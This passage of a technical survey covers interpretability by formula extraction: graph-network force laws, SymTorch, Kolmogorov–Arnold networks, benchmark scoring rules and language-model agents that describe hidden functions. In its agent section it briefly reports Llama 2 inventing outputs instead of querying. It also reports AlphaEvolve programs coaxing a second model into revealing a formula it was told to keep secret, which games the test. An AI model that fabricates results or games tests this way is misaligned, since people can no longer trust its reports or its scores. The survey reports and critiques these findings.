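4. Put the chosen expression into the network in place of the component.
5. Measure the performance of the whole network again.

The last step is needed because a small error in one component can grow in later layers.

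Researchers can compare the extracted formula with the network component it is supposed to describe, or with the law that generated the data. If the network hasn't learned the law, a formula can't match both the component and the law.

### Force laws in graph networks

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on simulated particles that attract or repel each other. The graph network in the paper contains two MLPs. One takes the properties of a pair of particles and produces a *message*, a list of numbers. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and the other MLP converts the total into the particle's acceleration. In physics, the forces on a particle add up in the same way, and dividing the total by the particle's mass gives its acceleration. The messages could therefore be forces,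 although the network is trained only to predict accelerations.

This division also makes the search manageable. If each MLP has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once covers 10¹⁸ pairs, while two separate searches cover only two billion formulas in total.

Suppose each message has as many numbers as the space has dimensions. An accurate network then has to convert any sum of messages into the sum of the corresponding forces, which works only if the messages are mixtures of the force components. For springs in two dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues recovered

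1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles and r is the straight-line distance. The springs have a natural length of 1 and exert a force proportional to r − 1. The horizontal part of that force is (r − 1)·Δx/r, or Δx − Δx/r. The expression is therefore 0.60 times the horizontal part plus about 1.36 times the vertical part, with a negligible constant.

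The researchers compared several ways of keeping the messages compact. The table shows, for the two-dimensional systems, how well mixtures of the true force components fit the most variable parts of the messages (as an R²):

| System | 100 numbers | 2 numbers | 100 numbers, L1 penalty | 100 numbers, Gaussian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged particles | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| 1/r force | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
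| 1/r² force | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |

Limiting the messages to two numbers worked on every system. Cranmer and colleagues say the L1 networks had the highest correlations with the true forces, but those networks failed completely on charged particles.

They also tried a problem with no known formula, which was to predict the excess of matter around a clump of dark matter from the clumps near it. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. They then repeated the procedure without the densest 20% of clumps and used these as a test:

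| Average error | Training clumps | Held-out clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

An astronomer would prefer the formula, but it fails as a description of the network on the held-out clumps. The average errors of the formula and the network differ by 0.053, so their outputs must differ by at least that much on average. This may be because the researchers refitted the formula's constants to the original data instead of to the network's outputs.

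### SymTorch

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, turned the procedure into a software package that can distil any component of a network written in PyTorch, a common programming library. The search itself uses PySR. To choose among expressions of increasing complexity, the package gives each one a score:

score = −log(loss / loss of the previous expression) / (increase in complexity).

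Complexity is roughly the number of nodes in the expression tree. These are some of the candidates for one message in a network trained on a 1/r² force, without their constant factors and offsets:

| Complexity | Expression | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx/r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m2·Δx/r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m2·(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m2·(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
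| 20 | (m2 + 0.06)·(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The rule selects the expression with complexity 18, narrowly over the one before it. The selected expression has the right form for the force law, but its loss is still 14% of the loss from always predicting a constant (0.0888), so it leaves out part of what the network does.

Tan and colleagues repeated the force-law experiment in two dimensions with four systems, each with two messages to explain. They added a version that starts with 100 numbers per message and removes those that vary least during training.

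| Version | Messages with the right form, out of 8 | Prediction error, 1/r² force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers | 4 | 24.07 |
| 2 numbers | 8 | 25.25 |
| 100 numbers, L1 penalty | 6 | 21.67 |
| 100 numbers, Gaussian penalty | 4 | 57.80 |
| Pruned during training | 8 | 23.77 |

The unrestricted network predicted the 1/r² system slightly better than the one restricted to two numbers, yet only one of its two messages for that system had the right form. Accurate predictions therefore don't guarantee that a network stores the force where this method can find it. The claimed advantage of pruning is that users don't need to know the number of dimensions beforehand, but the paper also describes pruning until the message size matches that number.

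"The right form" is a generous standard. One of the accepted expressions for charged particles is

q1·q2·(Δx − 0.033) / ((r + 0.036)·r²) + 0.086,

which has two stray constants inside the fraction and no Δy.

The formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² forces also lack m1, the mass of the particle receiving the message. The true force is proportional to m1·m2, so anyone using the force law as the answer key would mark these formulas wrong. But dividing that force by m1 gives an acceleration proportional to m2, and the network can predict correctly by adding accelerations instead of forces. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation of the framework, but it looks more like a success for an interpretability test, because the formula shows which of two equivalent methods the network uses. A researcher could confirm this by changing m1 alone and checking that the message stays the same.

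Their next test used physics-informed networks, which learn from a differential equation as those of Markidis did, but also from ten data points.

| System | True solution | Extracted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat flow | sin(3.142x)·e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t) |
| Travelling wave | sin(3.142x)·cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x)·cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | 1.005·e^(−2t)·cos(19.900t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t)·cos(19.625t) |

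The abstract calls these solutions exact. The first two are, apart from rounding, but the oscillator formula has no phase shift and its frequency is 1.4% too low, probably because the lower frequency partly makes up for the missing shift over the range tested. The table compares the formulas with the true solutions, so it doesn't show how closely the formulas match the networks. The heat network also learned a value of 0.196 for the rate at which heat spreads, while the extracted formula implies 0.201 and the true value is 0.200.

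In a harder test, the network had to find three hidden variables behind ten measurements. The data came from the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions follow a chaotic path with two lobes. The extracted equations reproduced the two lobes and predicted 200 new paths better than the network itself did. They aren't the Lorenz equations, however, and Tan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the network's arbitrary choice of coordinates. That choice can't fully explain it, because two of the extracted equations contain products of three variables. The Lorenz equations contain products of at most two, and a linear change of coordinates can't alter that. The researchers also acknowledge that the network learned the dynamics only approximately.

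### Formulas for parts of a language model

Tan and colleagues then replaced MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with 28 such layers. Each layer takes in and returns 1,536 numbers, far too many for symbolic regression. They compressed the inputs to the 32 directions along which they varied most and the outputs to 8, and searched for eight formulas with up to 32 variables each.

They measured the damage by the rise in *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The unchanged model's perplexity was 10.79. For comparison, they also tested skipping the layers entirely, and keeping the original MLPs but compressing their inputs and outputs in the same way.

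| Layers changed | Skipped | Original MLPs, compressed | Formulas, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.565 | 0.451 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 3.815 | 2.955 | 2.547 |
| 7 | 9.262 | 10.059 | 6.375 |
| 10 | 40.816 | 58.727 | 19.723 |

When one layer is replaced, the formulas do about as well as the compressed MLP, so most of the damage comes from the compression. But skipping that layer altogether worsens performance by only 0.565, and the formulas recover about a fifth of that, so they capture little of what the layer contributes. When more layers are replaced, the formulas do better than the compressed MLPs they are meant to imitate. This serves the experiment's purpose, which is to make the model faster, but it also means the formulas are not faithful copies, since those would have done as badly as the compressed MLPs.

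These were also the ten easiest layers to replace. In the model's second layer, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, while the formulas raised it by 1,982.

The package can also treat a whole language model as one function. The researchers asked Llama-3.2-1B to add, multiply, count and convert temperatures, and searched for formulas that matched its answers. The correct formula was among the candidates for every task except counting, but the scoring rule always preferred something else. For converting Celsius to Fahrenheit it chose

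1/((x − 168.86)(x − 129.65)) + x/(x − 51.87) + 33.79.

As printed, the formula converts 30 °C to about 32 °F, but the correct answer is 86 °F. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model mostly gets the tasks right, with some systematic errors. If so, either the formula contains a misprint or it describes the model badly.

A formula for a small region is easier to find than one for every input. SLIME, which the package includes, works like LIME but fits a short formula around the chosen point instead of a straight line. Its formulas usually matched the network more closely than LIME's lines did, but some still fit poorly. For a network that predicts Californian house prices, SLIME's formulas had a negative R² at three of the five points tested, so a constant would have fit better.

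### Networks made of curves

Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark, who had worked on BIMT, also helped to develop Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which make the search for formulas easier by changing the network itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, let the connection from neuron i to neuron j apply its own function φ to the value it receives, while the receiving neuron only adds:

xj = φj1(x1) + φj2(x2) + … + φjn(xn).

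Each φ is the sum of a fixed curve (SiLU, the nonlinear function in the BIMT networks) and a *spline*, a smooth curve made of short pieces that training adjusts.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are named after a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded range can be built from one-variable functions and addition. The theorem uses only two layers of one-variable functions, but these may be too jagged to learn. Liu and colleagues therefore allow more layers, which often makes smooth functions possible.

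The distance formula fits this design well. A first layer of straight lines can produce x1 − x2 and x3 − x4, a second layer of parabolas can square and add them, and a final curve can take the square root. A product is more awkward. It can also be built from two squares, ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)², but small errors in the curves then leave extra terms. If the two quarters become 0.26 and 0.24, the result is x1·x2 + 0.02x1² + 0.02x2². *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) explains that *KAN 2.0* added neurons that multiply so that products take up less of the network.

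To get a formula, the user trains the network with a penalty that flattens unneeded curves, prunes the connections whose curves have become almost flat, and replaces each remaining curve with a named function. Matching a curve to a sine, for example, means finding constants a, b, c and d for which c·sin(ax + b) + d closely fits the curve.

*SW-KAN* (2026), which presents a new variety of these networks, states that this kind of extraction makes them interpretable in a mathematically meaningful sense, unlike explanations added afterwards. That claim is reasonable for the curves, which are the steps the network takes. The function names given to the curves are less certain because someone has to choose them after training. Between −1 and 1, cos(x) and 0.995 − 0.458x² differ by less than 0.006. If the network's error is about that large, either name fits, and a user who expects a cosine can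 choose one. Outside that range the two functions diverge, giving −0.99 and −3.13 at x = 3.

Liu and colleagues consider it a strength that people can interact easily with the networks. In two scientific examples, from knot theory and the physics of disordered materials, they present the networks as "collaborators" that help scientists to discover or rediscover laws. A scientist's judgement is welcome there, but in a formula task, a user who knows the target formula can steer each choice towards it. A fairer test would fix the list of functions and the selection rule in advance, or have someone who hasn't seen the formula choose the function for each curve. It would also report every function that fits a curve to within the network's error.

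Comparisons with ordinary networks have mostly measured accuracy. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network has several times as many parameters as an MLP of the same shape, because each curve needs one parameter per piece, plus a few more. Liu and colleagues report that their networks still match or beat much larger MLPs at fitting functions. According to *SW-KAN*, Wang and colleagues later found that physics-informed versions learned faster than MLPs and were more accurate on problems in solid mechanics. Neither result measures how often the networks yield the right formula. In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) expect good recovery only for formulas that suit the chosen architecture, and the trouble with products suggests the same.

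### When two expressions count as the same

Scoring an extracted formula starts with its numerical error, but a wrong formula can also have a small error. Comparing the formula's text with the correct answer is unreliable too, because the same formula can be written in different ways. For example, (x − 1)(x + 1) expands to x² − 1, so a test has to count the two as the same answer.

ERBench is a benchmark for programs that recover formulas from data. It has 10,000 public formulas, which include the Feynman equations and SRSD, and a secret set of 1,000 for evaluation. Kahlmeyer and colleagues accept an answer if its difference from the target is constant, or if its ratio to the target is constant and not zero:

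| Target | Answer | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| x² − 1 | (x − 1)(x + 1) | Yes, the difference is 0 |
| x² − 1 | x² | Yes, the difference is always −1 |
| x² | 3x² | Yes, the ratio is always 3 |
| x² | 3x² + 1 | No, neither is constant |
| sin(πx) | sin(3.144x) | No, neither is constant |

Both kinds of leniency are risky when the formula is supposed to describe a network. For example, a formula that is always 1 too high gets every output wrong. But strict checks on constants can wrongly reject a good formula, because a trained network rarely learns π exactly. Tan and colleagues count all three formulas from the physics-informed networks as recovered, but ERBench would reject them, so recovery rates from the two papers are not comparable. For a network, it seems sensible to check the form of the expression and the values of its constants separately.

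No algorithm can decide in every case whether two expressions are equivalent, and algebra software sometimes fails to simplify a correct answer. Kahlmeyer and colleagues evaluate both expressions at 1,000 random points between −100 and 100 and check whether their difference or ratio is constant. In their trial, this was as accurate as algebra and took 0.03 seconds instead of 2.55. The trial was fairly easy, since they made the wrong answers by replacing a variable x with x + 1. The range is also too wide for judging a description of a network trained on inputs between −1 and 1, because the network may follow the formula only on those inputs.

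*Tree edit distance* also allows partial credit. It counts the node insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one expression tree into the other. Changing (x + y)·z into (x + y) + z takes one edit, or 0.1 after dividing by the ten nodes in the two trees. Changing x·x − 1 into (x − 1)(x + 1) takes five edits for twelve nodes, or 0.42, even though the two expressions are equal. ERBench reduces this problem by first converting both expressions to a standard form.

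The *Jaccard index* is the number of distinct subexpressions that two formulas share, divided by the number that occur in either. For example, (x + y)·z and (x + y) + z share four of six subexpressions (x, y, z and x + y), so their index is 0.67.

| Program | Formulas recovered | Jaccard index | Tree edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29% | 0.49 | 13.4 |
| gplearn | 5% | 0.27 | 45.2 |
| DSR | 0% | 0.28 | 17.6 |
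| E2E | 0% | 0.17 | 30.4 |
| Operon | 0% | 0.13 | 37.0 |
| Linear regression | 0% | 0.25 | 14.6 |

Operon was among the most accurate predictors in the tests by Aldeia and de França, but here it recovered no formulas on its default settings. Linear regression has a better edit distance than every program except PySR, because a short wrong formula takes few edits to correct.

On average, PySR's answers share 0.49 of their components with the target, but this figure includes its correct answers. If those score close to 1, the incorrect ones would average only about 0.28, barely above linear regression. That is lower than the one half that Kahlmeyer and colleagues report for the incorrect answers.

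SymTorch depends on PySR, so PySR's results matter for distillation. On the Feynman equations, PySR recovered nearly all formulas with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13. When distillation fails on a network, the search may be the cause, so a useful control is to run the same search on clean data from the target formula.

Testing a formula outside the training range helps to show whether it is the underlying law. But a formula that accurately describes a network should fail there whenever the network does, and the dark-matter formula did not.

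### Describing the data instead of the network

In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, Wetzel (2024) constructed a dataset with two classes of points. In one class, x1·x2 and x3·x4 are both above 1, and in the other both are below 1, so either product is enough to separate the classes. Symbolic regression on the class labels returned x1·x2, but a network trained on the same points relied on x1·x2 + x3·x4.

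Fitting a formula to the network's yes-or-no answers on these points would not have helped, because x1·x2 also reproduces them. The two explanations give different answers only where one product is above 1 and the other below, and the data contain almost no such points. For example, if the products are 1.5 and 0.2, the point is in the upper class under the first explanation but in the lower class under the second if the network's threshold for the sum is around 2.

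Wetzel found the sum by examining the slopes of the network's output. Before its final step, a classifier's output may be φ(g), where g is a simple quantity and φ is an unknown monotonic function. Applying φ changes how steep the output is, but not the direction in which it rises fastest. He therefore searched for an expression that rises fastest in the same direction as the network's output at every data point.

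The method recovered the right form in most of his other experiments. In one of them, the rule for the upper class was

x1·x2 / ((x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)²) > 1,

and the search returned x1·x2 − ((x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)²). Wetzel describes this as a failure to learn the division, probably caused by an approximation. But a ratio with a positive denominator is above 1 exactly when the numerator minus the denominator is above 0. Both expressions classify every point identically, and the network had no obvious reason to prefer the ratio.

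When an extracted formula differs from the target formula, testing the network can show whether the extraction method failed or the network learned something other than the target. Suppose the target contains a ratio and the extracted formula has a difference in its place. If the numerator and denominator are 2 and 1 at one point and 4 and 2 at another, the ratio is 2 at both points, while the difference rises from 1 to 2. If the network's output before the final step is the same at both points, that supports the ratio. If it is instead the same at the first point and at one where the numerator is 3 and the denominator is 2, that supports the difference, and the extracted formula was right about the network.

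## Testing language-model agents that describe unknown functions

The symbolic regression programs used in SymTorch and ERBench search for a formula that fits the data they are given. An *agent*, here a language model that can run commands and read the results, can also choose which data to collect. In a black-box function test, the agent sends inputs to a hidden function, receives the outputs, and writes a description of the function, usually in words and as code. It can't see the function's code or, if the function is a trained network, its weights.

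The ability to describe unknown functions matters because many automated interpretability methods already ask a language model to describe a neuron or other part of a network from examples of its inputs and outputs.

### FIND

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built a benchmark of more than 2,000 such functions. Half work on strings or words in some way, and 1,000 take a number and return a number. The numeric ones start from a simple function, such as a straight line, |x|, a square root or a sine, with a random scale and offset. Four complications each affect roughly 15% of them:

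- *Composition*: the function is the sum or product of two simple ones, such as (ax + b) + |x|.
- *Noise*: each output includes a random amount.
- *Corrupted interval*: on part of the range, values close to the function's average replace the correct outputs.
- *Approximation*: a small network, trained to imitate the simple function, takes its place.

The numeric compositions never put one function inside another, so they don't test nested steps such as the square root of a sum. The approximations are the closest to ordinary interpretability work because the agents examine trained neural networks. These networks learned from inputs between −100 and 100, but the agents can test values from −128 to 128. Nothing in training makes a network fitted to a sine keep oscillating outside the training range, so an agent that reports a straight line there may be describing the network correctly.

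The prompt tells the agent that outputs may be noisy and that the function may behave differently on some interval. The agent has to return a description in words, a statement about any such interval, and Python code. If f is the hidden function and g is the agent's code, the answer counts as a success when

E[(f − g)²] / E[f²] < 0.1,

where E is the average over inputs from −128 to 128.

GPT-4 succeeded on 33% of the numeric functions, GPT-3.5 on 12%, and the two versions of Llama 2 on 1% and 0%. Llama 2 often made up outputs without calling the function. These rates are now only of historical interest because all four models are several generations old.

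Schwettmann and colleagues found that complex functions were usually harder than simple ones, and that agents could miss a small corrupted interval. Code that omits such an interval can still pass the success rule. For example, suppose f(x) = x except between 0 and 20, where the output is 0. Code that returns x everywhere has an error of 0.002 and passes easily. The agent's statement about the interval would reveal the omission, but the numeric success rate depends only on the code.

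The scoring rule also had a large effect on results for the string functions. GPT-4's code reproduced the test outputs for only 23% of them, but its descriptions in words scored 82%. The 82% is how often another language model, given a description, picked the matching example out of three. A vague description is often enough to pick correctly, and guessing is right a third of the time.

### A fall in the wrong place

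One of the worked examples in the paper shows how much a numeric success can hide. The hidden function was

f(x) = −4.5·tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2.

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, so f stays near 9.7 on the left, falls steeply around x = 5.7, and stays near 0.7 on the right. GPT-4 sensibly tried a few widely spaced inputs first and then every whole number from −50 to 50. It then reported that the output decreases as x goes from −6 to 0, with some noise. Its code returns 9.7 up to −6, then 9.7 − 9·((x + 6)/6)² up to 0, and 0.7 after that.

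| x | Hidden function | GPT-4's code |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 9.70 | 9.70 |
| −3 | 9.70 | 7.45 |
| 0 | 9.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 9.67 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 8.05 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 3.81 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 1.23 | 0.70 |

The description is wrong about where the fall happens, how it happens, and whether there is noise, yet the code passes. Its average squared error over the whole range is 2.03 and the average of f² is 49.2, a ratio of 0.041. The code is off by more than 1 only between about −4 and 6.7, which is 4% of the range, and the long flat stretches on either side keep the average error low. An abrupt drop from 9.7 to 0.7 placed anywhere between about −10 and 21 would pass.

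Dividing by E[f²] makes the rule even more lenient, because it lowers the error for functions whose values are far from zero, however little they vary. If the offset were 30 instead of 5.2, the function would fall from 34.5 to 25.5, and an agent that answered "always 30.2" would get an error of 0.02. Dividing by the variance of f instead, as R² does, removes this advantage and gives GPT-4's code an error of 0.101, just above the threshold.

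A test aimed at the transition catches the mistake by a wider margin. Restricting the test inputs to the range from −10 to 10 raises the original error score from 0.041 to 0.36. An even more direct test compares the inputs at which the two curves pass the halfway value of 5.2, which are 5.7 for the hidden function and −1.8 for the code. The largest single error also reveals the mistake, because it is about 9, the full height of the fall.

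A tester who doesn't know where to look can search for inputs on which the hidden function and the agent's code differ. *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark in which agents reconstruct hidden programs, does this with a tester that has access to both. Random inputs are a poor substitute, because twenty of them have about a 43% chance of all missing the 4% of the range where GPT-4's code is clearly wrong.

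The agent could have caught the error by running its code on the inputs it had already tried. Its first batch of queries had returned 9.7 at x = 0, where the code gives 0.7.

### Agents from 2025 and 2026

Later benchmarks set similar tasks for newer models, but their rules differ too much for a direct comparison with FIND. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 96 hidden systems, including programs, circuits and moving objects. After 10 or 20 rounds of queries, a model had to predict the outputs for new inputs. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged over 70% on most of the easy systems and about 40% on most of the hard ones. According to the researchers, the models' main weakness was planning which inputs to try.

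*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei et al., 2026) used a task closer to symbolic regression. Agents set the values of three to five variables, observed the result, and had to find an expression such as A + B/C. Success rates were low, but the models were old ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Agents instructed to change one variable at a time, as science teachers advise, did significantly better. These agents were also told whether each guess was correct and could try again, which may explain some of the improvement.

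The most recent results come from NewtonBench, which *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes as 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. The hidden laws are altered versions of real ones, so remembering the textbook doesn't help much. In a gravity task, for example, the agent chooses two masses and a distance and receives the force. The law may stand alone or form part of a larger system. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, measured how often three models recovered the law:

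| Model | Law alone, easy | Law alone, hard | Complex system, hard | All tasks | All tasks, with EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.1% | 44.4% | 3.7% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% | 37.7% | 53.0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 94.4% | 56.9% | 12.5% | 66.5% | 72.1% |

Every column except the last shows results for a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and experiments. None of the three models is a flagship, so the strongest current systems may well do better. These three usually recover an easy law that stands alone, but most of the time they fail to recover a hard law inside a complex system.

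The researchers also added EpiCompass, which keeps a list of the agent's hypotheses, replays each one on all the experiments so far, and marks which results support or conflict with it. GPT-4's tanh description would have failed this check. The plain Flash-Lite agent made claims that its own data didn't support in 25.1% of the runs the researchers analysed, and EpiCompass reduced this only to 19.8%. It had a larger effect on how often the agent kept a hypothesis after noticing evidence against it, which fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) similarly reports that models of various sizes were overconfident and stopped investigating too early when describing code they could only call.

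It is less clear how much agents would gain from choosing better queries. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, have a language model propose many candidate programs and then query the input expected to rule out the most. If the candidates are x and |x|, for instance, only a negative input can distinguish them. On CodeARC this raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points compared with an agent that relied on the language model alone, with up to 10.5 fewer examples. But Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, tried a similar idea on NewtonBench with GPT-4.1 and found that random inputs did about as well. With access to a Python interpreter, the agents recovered 11 of 24 laws from random inputs and 10 of 24 from inputs on which their hypotheses disagreed. The samples are small, and the agents had already varied each input separately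 before the two methods diverged. Differences between the tasks may also explain the results. An agent can learn a lot about a smooth law from a few points almost anywhere, whereas a program can have a special case that only a well-chosen input triggers.

### Accurate predictions and correct laws

NewtonBench scores the recovered law separately from the numerical error. A language model judges whether the agent's law has the same form as the true one, allowing for algebraic rewriting and different constants. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that this standard is stricter than numerical accuracy.

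One method can predict a system much more accurately than another without explaining it any better. On easy tasks with GPT-4.1-mini and a Python interpreter, Mandve and Fernando's method and a free-form agent both recovered 54.2% of the laws, but the method's average numerical error was 0.29 and the agent's was 1.05. Yu and colleagues also ran their agents on *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), which scores predictions and explanations separately. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, EpiCompass reduced the prediction error from 0.121 to 0.012, while the explanation score fell from 0.539 to 0.506.

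Mandve and Fernando also audited NewtonBench's numerical score and found faults of the same kind as FIND's. The score compares log(1 + |f|) with log(1 + |g|), so it ignores signs, and an answer of 2 counts as perfect when the true value is −2. Two of their 576 submissions had sign errors and still received error scores below 0.1. The score also skips inputs for which the agent's code returns no number. One submission gave predictions at only 770 of the 4,259 points where the true law has a value, yet its error score of 0.957 did not look unusual.

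Agents can also succeed without investigating the function. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a guessing game for AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs. For a penalty, its programs could evaluate a hidden function or ask simple questions of a second language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The best programs worded a question so that the second model revealed the formula. FIND has a similar weakness. It stores each function as a Python script, so anyone who reruns it with a modern agent has to make sure that the agent can call the script but not open it.

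### Identical outputs, different mechanisms

Even a perfect score on a black-box test provides no evidence about internal mechanism. FIND's functions include |x|, and the networks that Liao and colleagues studied had two exact methods for computing absolute values. An agent that can only submit inputs would receive the same outputs from two networks that used different methods, so it could correctly describe both as returning the absolute value but couldn't tell which method either one used.

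The test does not compare the steps in an agent's code with the steps the function takes. The code can obscure this because it consists of steps, but those steps are one way to reproduce the outputs. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling FIND a test of necessary but not sufficient abilities and noting that most interpretability work examines a model's internals.

Some of Yin and colleagues' tasks go a little further. In their circuit task, the agent sees the output of every logic gate as well as the final result, and it has to predict all of them for new inputs. A comparable test on a trained network would let the agent read and change activations. The answer key would then need to describe the network's actual mechanism, which FIND doesn't provide for its trained networks.

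## Finding circuits in transformers that write formulas

Researchers who study a formula-writing transformer know which symbol it should write next, because they generated its data from a known formula. They can also change its activations, which FIND's agents can't do. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, preprint, February 2026) looks for the components that lead one such transformer to write a particular operator, such as a sine or a plus sign.

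### From data points to an expression

The transformer is NeSymReS, which Biggio, Bendinelli and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales*. Its encoder reads the data and its decoder writes the formula, which can have up to three input variables. If the data come from x1 + sin(x2), for example, the decoder's task is to write that formula.

1. The program converts every number to 16 binary digits, because outputs can be so large or small that they would disrupt training. One digit gives the sign, five the scale and ten the precise value, so 3 becomes 0 10000 1000000000. A data point has three inputs and an output, which makes 64 digits, with zeros for any input that the formula doesn't use.
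2. The encoder combines information from all the points. Comparing every point with every other would be slow, so each layer has 50 learned vectors that first collect information from the points and then pass it back to them. For 500 points, this takes 50,000 comparisons instead of 250,000. A final step compresses the result into ten vectors. The order of the points makes no difference.
3. The decoder writes the expression in Polish notation, here + x1 sin x2. At each step it uses the ten vectors and the symbols written so far to give every possible next symbol a probability.
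4. A *beam search* keeps the most likely partial expressions, 32 by default, so that one poor choice doesn't ruin the answer.
5. The decoder writes a placeholder wherever a constant belongs. BFGS, a standard optimisation program, then finds the values that fit the data best.

Biggio and colleagues trained the model on about 225 million generated equations. Van Breda and Acar tested the released version on 10,000 formulas without constants. It reconstructed 61.3% of them and produced no valid expression for another 31.8%. On 1,000 formulas with constants, it reconstructed 42.9%, and over half of that performance depended on BFGS, which isn't part of the network. Van Breda and Acar therefore left constants out of the circuit study. Logarithms were a particular weakness, appearing 56 times in the formulas the model reconstructed and 1,676 times in those for which it produced no valid expression.

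### How the search works

Van Breda and Acar searched for circuits only in the encoder and left the decoder intact. The encoder has 13 attention blocks, each with eight attention heads and an MLP, which makes 117 components. For each of eight operators they collected 500 expressions, 100 for finding and evaluating circuits and 400 for testing whether they generalise. They used only expressions that the model reconstructs correctly, so that any failure would come from the patching. They also excluded close relatives of the operator, such as cosines from the sine set.

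To test a candidate circuit, they replace the activations of every component outside it and check whether the decoder still writes the operator at the right place. They compared three replacements:

- *Mean patching* uses each component's average activation over 1,000 equations from the model's training.
- *Resample patching* changes the operator in the expression, for example from x1 + sin(x2) to x1 + exp(x2), and runs the encoder on the new data. It does this for all suitable alternatives and averages the activations.
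- *Single replacement* uses only the most closely related operator, such as cosine for sine.

There are about 1.7 × 10³⁵ possible subsets of 117 components, so the researchers wrote an evolutionary search program called PATCHES. Each candidate is a list of 117 numbers between 0 and 1, and a component is out of the circuit if its number is above 0.5. PATCHES tests 40 candidates, shifts its sampling towards the best ones, and repeats this for 250 generations. It tries to minimise

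F(C) = |C| + 100 · Σ max(0, Ti − Si(C)),

where |C| is the number of components in circuit C, Si is its score on measure i, and Ti is the score it needs. A circuit that meets every requirement is penalised only for its size.

With a weight of 100, each percentage point of accuracy below the requirement adds as much to F as one component. If the required accuracy is 0.60, a circuit with 57 components and an accuracy of 0.60 has F = 57, while one with 50 components and an accuracy of 0.57 has F = 53. The search ranks the second higher, although it misses the requirement. The final circuits therefore need a separate evaluation.

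### Three criteria and the sine circuit

Van Breda and Acar call a circuit correct if it meets three criteria:

- *Faithfulness*: with only the circuit active, performance stays within 10 percentage points of the full model's.
- *Completeness*: with the circuit replaced and everything else active, performance falls below 25%.
- *Minimality*: replacing any one component of the circuit as well as everything outside it lowers performance by at least 10 points compared with the full model.

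They measure performance in two ways. Top-k accuracy is the share of expressions for which the correct symbol is among the decoder's k most likely choices, with k from 1 to 3. The alternative is a normalised *logit score*, based on the raw score that the decoder gives the correct symbol. The main example is a sine circuit with 57 components, found with mean patching and top-k accuracy. A second sine circuit comes from a search that used logit scores instead. These are the results on the 400 held-out expressions:

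| Active part of the encoder | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | Logit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Only the 57-component circuit | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Everything except that circuit | – | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Only the 52-component circuit | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The 57 components are enough to keep the sine among the top three choices every time, and without them it never ranks that high. But their logit score is 0.19 below the full model's, so the circuit would fail a faithfulness test based on that score.

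The second circuit also shows how weak the minimality criterion is, because it meets the accuracy requirements with five fewer components than the 57-component circuit. The larger circuit is minimal only in the sense that removing any single component would make it fail those requirements.

### The 28 circuits

Van Breda and Acar report 28 circuits of 47 to 91 components each. This is 40% to 78% of the encoder's components, though they describe it as a share of the whole model, whose decoder stays active throughout. Thirteen of the circuits meet all three criteria.

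| Patching method | Circuits | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12 | 11 |
| Resample | 12 | 2 |
| Single replacement | 4 | 0 |

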